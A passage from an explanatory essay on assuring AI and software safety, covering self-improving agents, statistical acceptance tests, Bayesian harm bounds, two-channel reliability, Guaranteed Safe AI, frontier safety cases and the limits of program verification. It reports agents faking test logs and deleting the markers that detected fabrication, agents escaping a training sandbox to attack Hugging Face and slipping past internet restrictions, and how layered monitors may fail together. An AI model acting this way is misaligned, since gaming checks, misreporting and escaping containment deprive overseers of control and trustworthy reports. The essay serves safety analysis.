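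The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. One likely reason is that choosing the top scorer from many agents partly selects for luck. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with better benchmark scores is better at improving itself, and they recognise that an agent could become less safe while its scores go up.

Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes more direct failures in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. In some cases the agent wrote a fake log showing that its tests had passed, without running them, and later took the log as evidence that its code worked. When the researchers rewarded it for avoiding such fabrications, some versions removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect fabrications, despite instructions not to. One got a perfect score this way. The researchers discovered this because they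 had a record of every change.

Researchers have since extended this kind of system. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose and apply improvements, and extends the method beyond coding. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025, which guides its search by a measure of how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has only an estimate of that value.

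Other work changes only an agent's "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts edits based on the agent's behaviour in tests, and found gains in all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tried. It studied limited edits on fixed benchmarks, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agent could change itself without such limits.

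### A budget for mistakes

Good scores don't show how likely it is that an agent has adopted a change that doesn't help. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit that probability across the agent's whole series of changes. Their system freezes a proposed change, compares the new and old versions on fresh test cases, and adopts the new one only if the evidence is strong enough. It sets aside part of a fixed error budget before seeing any of that evidence.

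The total budget is δ, and attempt k gets a part of it, α_k, which is the highest chance the k-th test may have of passing a change that brings no improvement. As with the limits δ/2, δ/4 and so on, the parts never add up to more than δ. One suitable schedule is α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)). With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. The attempts don't need to be independent of each other.

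Wu and colleagues describe one such test as a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction of it on the new version in each fresh comparison. If the new version is no better, the expected stake never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. To pass, the stake must therefore reach 40 on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth. The system can check the stake after every comparison without weakening the guarantee.

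In one experiment, the system adjusted the settings of a program for numerical integration. When it adopted any change that did well in a quick screening, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final share of problems solved rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler method that allowed a 5% chance of error on each test also adopted no useless changes, needed fewer comparisons and ended with a slightly higher score.

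The difference was clearer on artificial data. With the budget, between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs included a change that brought no improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the simpler method. But nearly all the mistakes avoided were changes with no effect, and the budget also led the system to reject useful changes, so its final performance was lower. In one setting, the system had a 28.7% chance of accepting a real but small gain at an error level of 5%, and only a 4.6% chance at the level allowed on the tenth attempt.

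Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The system adopted the first proposed change after it raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh comparisons. It rejected the second, which had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain on fresh comparisons. Two decisions are too few to measure an error rate. Wu and colleagues also don't count some positive results from older experiments as certified improvements, because the reported bounds don't support that claim.

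The theorem concerns average scores and, as the paper states, doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. As with a Gödel machine, an agent that clears files could improve its average score while deleting needed files more often. The guarantee also holds only if the agent can't alter the tests, the data or the record of its budget use. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) likewise calls for keeping evaluators, logs and permissions outside the parts an agent can modify, and lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as an open problem.

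*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on this method and corrects for any effect an adopted change has on the conditions under which the system tests it. The statistical parts have published guarantees, but the paper does not prove that the combined system is safe when the agent chooses which changes to propose.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address a different weakness. A change may repair failures while damaging what already worked. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of its tasks, and their rule for accepting new versions allows an average change of up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the tasks the agent handles well. The rule treats all of that change as a possible loss, which could lower the overall score by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. It accepts the new version only if gains on the failed tasks raise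 the overall score by more than 0.04 plus an allowance for measurement error.

If the agent already scores well above 0.95, the rule can't certify any further gain, because the room left for improvement is smaller than the loss the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on measuring each candidate's own losses can certify gains above that level, but it can require more evaluation as the gains get smaller. It may therefore take a lot of evaluation to establish that a change improves an agent that is already very reliable.

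### A bound on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors apply graded reasoning to single actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They seek an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm when the true theory of the world is unknown.

The method starts with a set of theories, each with a prior probability, and updates these as observations come in. If one of the theories really is producing the observations, its probability is unlikely to collapse. The chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, for much the same reason that a bet on a useless change rarely multiplies the stake. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action:

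true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories, of P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, data, action) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The true theory's current probability is at least δ times its prior, so dividing it by that product gives at least 1. The true theory's entry is therefore at least as large as the true probability of harm. Nobody knows which entry is the true theory's, so the bound uses the largest.

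Suppose the file-clearer's designers consider ten theories, each with a prior of 0.1, and set δ at 0.05, so the divisor is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. After months of logs, the theory that the index is accurate has probability 0.999, and under it tonight's deletion has a 0.0001 chance of causing harm. A theory that the index misses files behind junctions has probability 0.001, and under it harm is certain. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm and dividing by 0.005 gives about 0.02 and 0.2. The bound is the larger figure, 20%, while a plain average over the theories gives only about 0.1%. The bound is much more cautious because a theory that predicts certain harm can set it even when that theory is unlikely.

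A sharper version excludes theories that have become too improbable. In the example, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's probability stays above 0.005, so the designers could set aside the junction theory, whose probability is 0.001. The bound then falls to 0.0001, but it relies on the observations not having misled the designers by pushing the true theory's probability to 0.005 or below, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

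The prior has a large effect. If each theory had a prior of one in a million, the first formula would give a value far above 1 for the same figures, which would be useless for judging the risk. Computing the probabilities for a realistic set of theories would also require much of the reasoning that Soares and Fallenstein say an agent can't finish.

Above all, the set has to include the true theory. If the designers never thought of junctions, and the computers in their logs had none, every clean night would make the accurate-index theory more probable. The calculated bound would therefore be low even on the first night the agent encountered a disk full of junctions.

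## The view that proof and degrees do different jobs

An engineer who accepts Hume's first step is less than certain of her proof about the file-clearing agent, but she can still treat it differently from a log of clean nights. The log is evidence that the agent deletes no needed file. The proof derives that claim from premises, such as the accuracy of the index, so that evidence for the premises becomes evidence for the claim. On this view, deduction carries support from the premises to the conclusion, and the premises have support only in degrees.

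### Adding up the doubts

The American philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much support can get lost on the way. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty. Adams's result is that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The derivation is short:

1. In a valid argument, the conclusion can't be false while all the premises are true. So whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false.
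2. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false.
3. With two premises, A and B, at least one is false if A is false, or if B is false and A is true. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up, and the second probability is at most the uncertainty of B. The total is therefore at most the uncertainty of A plus the uncertainty of B. Bringing in further premises one at a time extends this to any number.

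Suppose a proof checker has accepted the engineer's proof that the code meets its specification, and she has these doubts about tonight's run:

- 0.01 that the index is inaccurate when the agent deletes something
- 0.02 that the specification is wrong, so that code could meet it and still delete a needed file although the index is accurate
- 0.0001 that the checker is faulty and accepted a bad proof.

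If none of these things has gone wrong, the agent deletes no needed file. The doubts add up to 0.0301, so the conclusion has support of at least 0.9699. Any doubt about the processor would increase that total.

The bound holds whether or not the doubts are related. If they are independent, the probability that all three premises are true is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9999, or about 0.9701. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 0.98. The conclusion can be even more probable, because an error in the index matters only if it concerns a file the agent plans to delete.

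The engineer can also use the sum to decide where to spend her time. Replacing the checker with a flawless one would raise the bound by 0.0001, while halving her doubt about the specification would raise it by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

In *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) instead give a conclusion the score of its least reliable premise, which here would be 0.98. They take this "weakest link" rule from possibilistic logic, in which degrees are not probabilities. The score can be far too high if it is read as a probability. With 1,000 independent premises that each have 99% support, the rule gives 99%, but the probability that all of them are true is below 0.01%.

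Adams's bound has the opposite weakness, and becomes useless when there are many doubtful premises. Suppose the index has 5,000 entries and the engineer treats the accuracy of each as a separate premise with a doubt of 0.001. The doubts add up to 5, so the bound is that the conclusion has support of at least −4, which is true of any statement. If the entries go wrong independently, the chance that all are accurate is about 0.7%, and if they only go wrong together, it is 99.9%. (The preface paradox, about an author who believes each sentence of her book but expects to find a mistake somewhere in it, has the same structure.)

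She can often get a useful figure by choosing the premises better. If the agent will delete only 12 files tonight, only the index entries for those 12 matter, and the doubts about them add up to 0.012. If one program writes all the entries, she can replace the 5,000 premises with the single premise that this program works. She can also change the system so that one false premise isn't enough to cause harm.

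### Software that may be perfect

Nuclear engineers give a reactor two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from the British power station Sizewell B. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

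Littlewood and Rushby call software "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can assign a probability to its being so. Formal verification raises that probability, though not to 1, because the specification may be wrong.

The probability of perfection is useful because assessors can multiply by it. They can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary systems, since both may be prone to fail in the same situations. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together on one demand in a million, but they actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

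Perfection is a property of the whole program, so it doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. The pair can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails every time the main system does. Whether the backup has a fault anywhere has nothing to do with which demand has just arrived, so:

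probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

This holds for known values of pA and pB, but assessors only have estimates, and these may be connected. Someone who sees the main system fail in a test may start to wonder whether the designers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into one number, C, the probability of a fault common to both, and assume that the pair always fails if there is one. Writing PA and PB for the assessors' own probabilities, they get:

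probability that both fail ≤ C + PA × PB

In their example, C = 10^-5, PA = 10^-3 and PB = 10^-2, which gives 2 × 10^-5, or one failure in 50,000 demands. So a backup that is only 99% likely to be perfect can make the pair 50 times as reliable as the main system alone. If PA and PB were both 10^-4, their product would fall to 10^-8, but the total would stay just above 10^-5 because of C. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10^-4 or 10^-5, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as a judgement that some doubt about shared faults always remains.

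The file-clearer could be arranged similarly, with a complex agent that proposes deletions and a guard of a few dozen lines that blocks the deletion of any file the operating system lists as open. If the guard used the dependency index instead, one error in the index could cause both programs to err. The list of open files avoids that problem but leaves out files that a running program needs and hasn't opened yet, so even a perfect guard of this kind would miss some wrongful deletions. Littlewood and Rushby also account for the harm done by a guard that acts when it shouldn't. Here, such a guard would block safe deletions, and the disk would slowly fill up.

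Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a guard check conditions close to the harm itself, such as how much fuel is in each tank, because a guard that checks a component against its detailed requirements will miss any mistake in those requirements. They describe a 2005 incident in which two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving fuel produced correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea in the requirements about when a fuel computer counts as healthy.

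### What failure-free operation adds

A record without failures also makes perfection more probable. Suppose the guard has a probability p of being perfect and, if it is imperfect, fails with probability f on each run. After n runs without a failure:

P(perfect) = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^n)

Suppose the prior probability that the guard is perfect, p, is 0.9, and an imperfect guard's chance of failing on each run, f, is 0.001. After 1,000 clean runs the probability of perfection is about 96%, and after 5,000 it is about 99.9%. But if an imperfect guard would fail once in a million runs, 5,000 clean runs raise the probability only from 90% to 90.04%, because such a guard would almost certainly have passed them too. The result depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand about imperfect guards. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues devote much of *Conservative claims about the probability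 of perfection of software-based systems* to the difficulty of stating such beliefs.

But a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if testing or verification for the final assessment reveals a fault, the engineers must replace the whole backup. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference.

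Littlewood and Rushby also report a method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that doesn't require independent beliefs about the two systems. They summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that pB is below 10^-4, they can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 10^8. This is Adams's bound again, with doubts of 0.05 and 0.10 adding up to 0.15. The chance of failure on the next demand could still be above 10^-8, because there may be a 15% chance that the pair is much worse than that, and the method doesn't limit how much worse.

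### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring the same division of labour to AI systems in general. They use the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" for their combination of specification, world model and verifier, which has to give a quantitative guarantee. Tests alone don't qualify, but the guarantee can take several forms, from weaker to stronger:

- an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, which approaches a correct limit as the verifier does more computing
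- a proved upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification
- a proof that the system meets the specification for every input.

The weakest form has the same drawback that the reviewer of MIRI's work saw in long-run guarantees. Even the strongest form assumes that the world model is accurate, which is doubtful.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, though a machine may have proposed it. At level 4, someone has proved that the model faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The specification "The agent issues no delete command for a file marked in the index" comes close to level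 5, because it holds whatever else happens on the computer. A claim about outcomes usually can't reach that level. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

They give a simple rule for combining a proof with doubt about the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.0001 and one step per night, that is about 0.9642 for a year. The rule assumes that the risk stays at or below ε each night, given that the model has been right so far. Without that assumption, Adams's bound still gives 1 − 365 × 0.0001 = 0.9635. Neither figure covers a mistake in the model from the start, such as leaving out junctions, so such a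 mistake needs its own premise.

Designers can also reduce the doubt by assuming less. It may be impossible to predict what a computer's users will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model contain a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check all of them. In the file-clearer's case, the model could allow any program to start at any moment. The proof would then fail because a program could start between the lookup and the deletion. The engineer would have to change the agent, perhaps by having it lock each file before the lookup. This would take more work, but she would no longer need a premise about when programs start.

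Specifications have a similar scale, from 0 to 7. Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, level 3 on hand-written rules for limited properties, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. "No live program loses a file it needs" is at about level 3, and a doubt of 0.02 seems reasonable. The doubt would be much greater for "The chatbot never gives harmful advice", because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The conclusion of a proof about the chatbot would be more valuable, but probably much less well supported.

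An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because the dangerous system needs to predict only the effects of its own plan, while the verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. Humans might also be unable to audit the system's model.

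A proved limit on the probability of harm is also useful only if the limit is low. If a machine makes DNA to order, a guarantee that at most 1% of orders result in a dangerous pathogen would offer little reassurance. Still, a central aim of the approach is to prove a limit rather than promise zero failures. Dalrymple set out the same aim in the thesis for Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

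Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They think that ruling out faults in a system requires a thorough understanding of how it works, and that people can't currently understand machine-learned systems this well. They would rather trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that check what it does, the simplest of which are guards that engineers can build and verify conventionally.

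This is closer to Guaranteed Safe AI than it sounds. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a proof about the inside of a neural network, since the verifier can check the network's output instead. If an agent submits a list of files to delete, checking the list is far easier than verifying the model that wrote it. Both approaches have the most difficulty when a guard has to recognise things in the world. The file-clearer's guard can get a list of open files from the operating system, but a self-driving car's guard has to detect other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. Such a guard is unlikely to be simple enough to call possibly perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest then using several guards of different kinds, with simpler guards monitoring the more complex ones.

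### Whether to put a number on an assurance case

In many industries, engineers justify relying on a system with an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress the difference between making a system more reliable and assuring it. Assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some limit, such as one failure per million demands.

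Their method for writing such cases, Assurance 2.0, separates logic from doubt. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the lower claims together imply the claim above them. Suppose the engineer has evidence that the file-clearer is safe on disks with and without junctions. She can conclude that it is safe on every disk it will encounter only if her evidence covers all disks of both kinds. Assurance 2.0 requires her to state that condition as a separate claim, and she may then notice that she has no evidence about network drives.

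Reviewers look for reasons to doubt any part of an assurance case. Its writers must resolve each doubt or show that any remaining doubt is a small enough risk to accept. The case is ready when no unresolved doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst accidents came from unexpected interactions between parts that were all working correctly. The corresponding error in an assurance case would be a false claim that safe parts make a safe whole, and deductive steps at least force the writers to state that claim explicitly.

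A large case can have hundreds of claims at the bottom, and adding up the doubts about that many claims can make Adams's bound useless even if the system is very safe. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers therefore judge whether the evidence for each claim is strong enough to accept it, and use probabilities to supplement that judgement.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA went further in a 2017 review of methods for calculating numerical confidence in assurance arguments. They found little evidence that any of the methods gave trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents had mostly offered an illustrative example with a plausible answer, and Graydon and Holloway constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

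This is a good reason not to treat 0.9699 as a measurement. The engineer had no record of similar specifications from which to calculate that 2% of them are wrong. If the right figure were 20%, the bound would fall to 0.7899. But the criticism doesn't affect Adams's result, which is a theorem, and rough numbers can still show which doubt matters most. Without numbers, reviewers who resolve 300 doubts one by one and consider each remaining risk negligible may not notice that those risks can add up to a large one.

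Neither method covers a doubt that nobody has thought of, though Littlewood and Rushby's C at least reserves a fixed amount for such oversights.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have started to write safety cases too. One kind argues that a model isn't able to cause a certain harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases, cites a template for this argument about cyberattacks. A simple version would rest on three premises: the model failed a set of tests, the tests cover every route to the harm, and they brought out the model's full ability. The first is easy to check, so nearly all the doubt concerns the other two. Once a model passes the tests, the argument no longer works, and the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold.

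OpenAI has had to do this for training as well as for release. In July 2026 its agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for strong isolation, records that agents can't alter, and live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. They also say automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards", and accepted that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour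 emerges at each level of capability.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would be a very large improvement.

By November the company was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including isolation, monitoring and training the model to behave well, so that if one layer fails, another can prevent or limit the harm.

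Littlewood and Rushby's analysis suggests caution about how much protection the layers provide together. Multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake if the same situations are hard for all of them, and a model that can escape a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor. The calculation would be safer if one layer were simple enough to be possibly perfect. The best candidate is probably the barrier that cuts the training computers off from the internet, since its specification is short and it can work without analysing what the model is doing.

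So far the record of such barriers isn't encouraging. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen isolation and network controls, then restarted a large training run on 28 August under new safety requirements. thezvi reports that in September an agent still got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. By Littlewood and Rushby's standard, one such failure shows that the barrier was imperfect. Repairing the gap may improve the barrier, but assessors would have to justify a new probability of perfection for the repaired version, and they have reason to start from a lower one after seeing the first design fail.

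OpenAI has since proposed that the whole industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Meeting that threshold would support one premise of a safety case, that monitors will notice when a model does something dangerous. The developer would also need evidence that a person or an automatic control will stop the model in time. One agent did lasting damage within two minutes when it deleted 48,218 files, so even a reliable monitor would have been too slow if it raised the alarm after five minutes.

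## How much doubt a finished proof leaves

The engineer had no records to support the figures she gave for her doubts about the file-clearing agent, which were 0.01 for the index, 0.02 for the specification and 0.0001 for the proof checker. People have gathered some evidence by attacking verified programs and proof checkers to see what breaks. Two older arguments, from 1979 and 1988, would make her figures look far too small whatever the attacks found.

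### The program in the proof and the program on the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that people who talk about proving programs correct use "program" to mean two different things. One is an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove things about. The other is the physical process that someone has set up on a computer to follow that structure, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it. Fetzer concluded that proof cannot, even in theory, be a general and completely reliable way to guarantee what programs do.

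Suppose the engineer has proved that the file-clearer deletes a file only if the index has no entry marking it as needed. If a worn memory chip turns a 1 into a 0 between the lookup and the deletion, the agent can still delete a marked file, although the proof contains no mistake. Fetzer's argument defeats the claim "This computer will never delete a marked file," but not the claim "If this computer executes instructions as its manual describes, it will never delete a marked file."

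In an online exchange two years later, Fetzer and Martin (1990) largely agreed on what the dispute was about. In his summary, Fetzer distinguished the view that proofs conclusively guarantee a program's performance from the view that they give only relative, inconclusive evidence of it. He wrote that what matters is how confident people need to be, and that they can't know how a system will perform without testing it. Charlie Martin replied that he found almost nothing in this to disagree with.

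Some computer scientists still think Fetzer's original claim was simply false. Ladkin (2019) offers a refutation a few lines long in *Fetzer*. Verification compares a program with a specification, and if the specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, even one running on real hardware. Ladkin is right that this makes "program verification is impossible" too broad. But a useful specification requires the machine to do something, and proving that a program meets it requires a premise about the machine.

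*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) compares verification with physics. Physicists prove theorems about mathematical models, and Newton's model is accurate enough to land a man on the moon even though it can't explain how an electron behaves. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. He adds that software is harder to test than a car. A driver can guess from a short trip how a car will handle a steep hill, but a program can be like a car that runs beautifully but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

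### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that writing down a proof does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. Opinion shifted towards the Americans only when a third group reached their result too.

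According to De Millo and colleagues, belief in a theorem comes from what happens after someone writes the proof. Mathematicians explain the proof to each other, referees read it, other people find their own proofs, and still others use the theorem in their work, where a contradiction might show up. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of one theorem about prime numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty.

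Software proofs get no such attention. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody will read it to the end or sketch it on a napkin for a friend, so people must either take it on faith or not believe it.

Machine checking answers most of this, since nobody then has to read the whole proof. People still have to trust the checker, but they can examine it in the way De Millo and colleagues describe. It is one program with many users, and when one of them finds a fault, every later proof benefits. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that people need to trust only a small core of the Lean proof checker, and that they can export a proof for a different program to check.

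De Millo and colleagues also wrongly predicted that a verifier would never accept a large program doing a real job. Engineers have since verified every function of seL4, the core of an operating system. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalls that when Harry Lewis chose the 1979 paper for a collection of classics, one of Lewis's colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

Other parts of the paper are still much more convincing. No proof can cover the step from people's wishes for a program to its specification, because the wishes are informal and the specification is formal. De Millo and colleagues also observe that comparing a program with its specification is a useful check only if people derived them independently. Suppose the engineer's proof fails on disks with junctions, and she gets it to work by adding "if the disk has no junctions" to the specification. The checker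 will now accept the proof even though the agent is no safer.

De Millo and colleagues also worried that designers who believe a system can't fail will remove its safeguards, so that a failure is massive when it does come. They call this the "Titanic effect". The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. An operator who stops making backups because someone has proved the file-clearer correct would be making the same mistake.

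Machine checking doesn't resolve Fetzer's objection, because it confirms that the derivation is valid, which he never disputed, and because the checker is itself a program running on a physical machine.

### A weekend of attacks on a verified library

In early 2026 a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a C library for compressing data, into Lean. It also proved that compressing data with the new version, lean-zip, and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level. In March, de Moura told an audience that this had been proved rather than tested.

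The programmer who writes at kirancodes.me then gave a Claude agent a weekend to break it. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically altered inputs, together with tools that detect misuse of memory. In 105 million runs it found two faults:

- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, could go past the end of the memory set aside for it. Every version of Lean up to then had this fault.
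- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had a denial-of-service fault, which lets someone put the program out of action with a suitable input.

The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the list of faults the tools looked for, which includes reading outside an array and using memory the program has already released. The absence of such faults is probably due partly to Lean as a programming language, since it manages memory for the programmer, while the theorem only concerns what data comes back.

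The denial-of-service fault is consistent with the theorem, which covers only data that has first been through lean-zip's own compressor. An attacker can write a malicious archive by hand, and the theorem doesn't cover what the program does with it. The specification did not require the program to survive a hostile file, though many users would take "proved correct" to include that. Weissenbacher (2026) therefore calls this a problem of validation, or whether a specification captures what people want, rather than verification.

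The distinction helps an engineer decide where to look, though it is little help to someone whose server has crashed. It also makes it too easy to defend the common claim that people don't find bugs in verified code. Paulson reaches this conclusion, citing the experience with seL4 and the testing of CompCert, a mostly verified compiler. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs in 2011, the bugs they found in CompCert were in its unverified parts. But if every fault that a theorem fails to rule out counts as lying outside the verified code, only a false premise or a bad proof could refute Paulson's claim.

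Faults often appear where verified code meets other code. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) and found such faults, as well as mistakes in specifications. The file-clearer could easily have such a fault. Suppose the code that reads the disk changes file names to lower case, the index keeps capital letters, and nobody has verified the code that passes names between them. The agent looks up "report.txt", finds no entry because the index has "Report.txt", and deletes a needed file, even though the verified code handled the name it received as proved.

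The developers of seL4 still test it for reasons like these. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test the parts of the kernel that the proof assumes are correct, unverified configurations, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface does what people intended. Each test either supports a premise or can reveal something the specification left out.

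### A proof checker that approved a bad proof

Doubt about the checker is different, because a faulty checker can lead people to accept an invalid derivation. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported such a case in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof is famously difficult, and Anthropic had announced a complete Lean version that took 13 million lines. Yet Lean 4.33.1 displayed its check marks beside a bogus proof only a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next release candidate.

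The theorem is true, so nobody ended up believing anything false. But the bogus proof got the same check marks as a real one, so anyone who relied on them would have had no warning.

The checker plainly may have a bug, but the engineer's doubt of 0.0001 covers only the chance that it is faulty and accepted a bad proof of hers. That chance can be much smaller than the chance of a bug. If a bug makes the checker wrongly accept only very strange proofs, an honest engineer will probably never write one by accident.

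The risk is greater if a program writes the proofs by trying things until the checker accepts one. Suppose a bug makes the checker accept one wrong proof in 10 million. An engineer who submits ten wrong drafts has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting one accepted. A search program that submits a million has about a 10% chance, if each attempt is independent, and a program that has learned what the bug looks like needs only one attempt. Agents that rewrite their own code have already faked test logs and removed the markers that would have exposed this, so an agent could plausibly cheat a proof checker too. An engineer can therefore have more reason to trust the same checker with her own proofs than with an agent's.

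A second checker reduces this doubt if different people wrote it and it works differently, because a trick that gets a false proof past one checker will often fail on the other. It helps less if both checkers depend on the same faulty component. Lean is written largely in Lean, so a fault in the Lean runtime, such as the one the Claude agent found, could in principle also affect the program that checks the proofs.

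### Certificates and rounding

Verifiers for neural networks try to prove statements such as "For every input in this range, the network's score stays above 0.5." The network computes that score through many multiplications and additions, which are usually treated as exact in the proof. Computers round the results, however, and the rounding can make a certified statement false even if the proof is correct for exact numbers.

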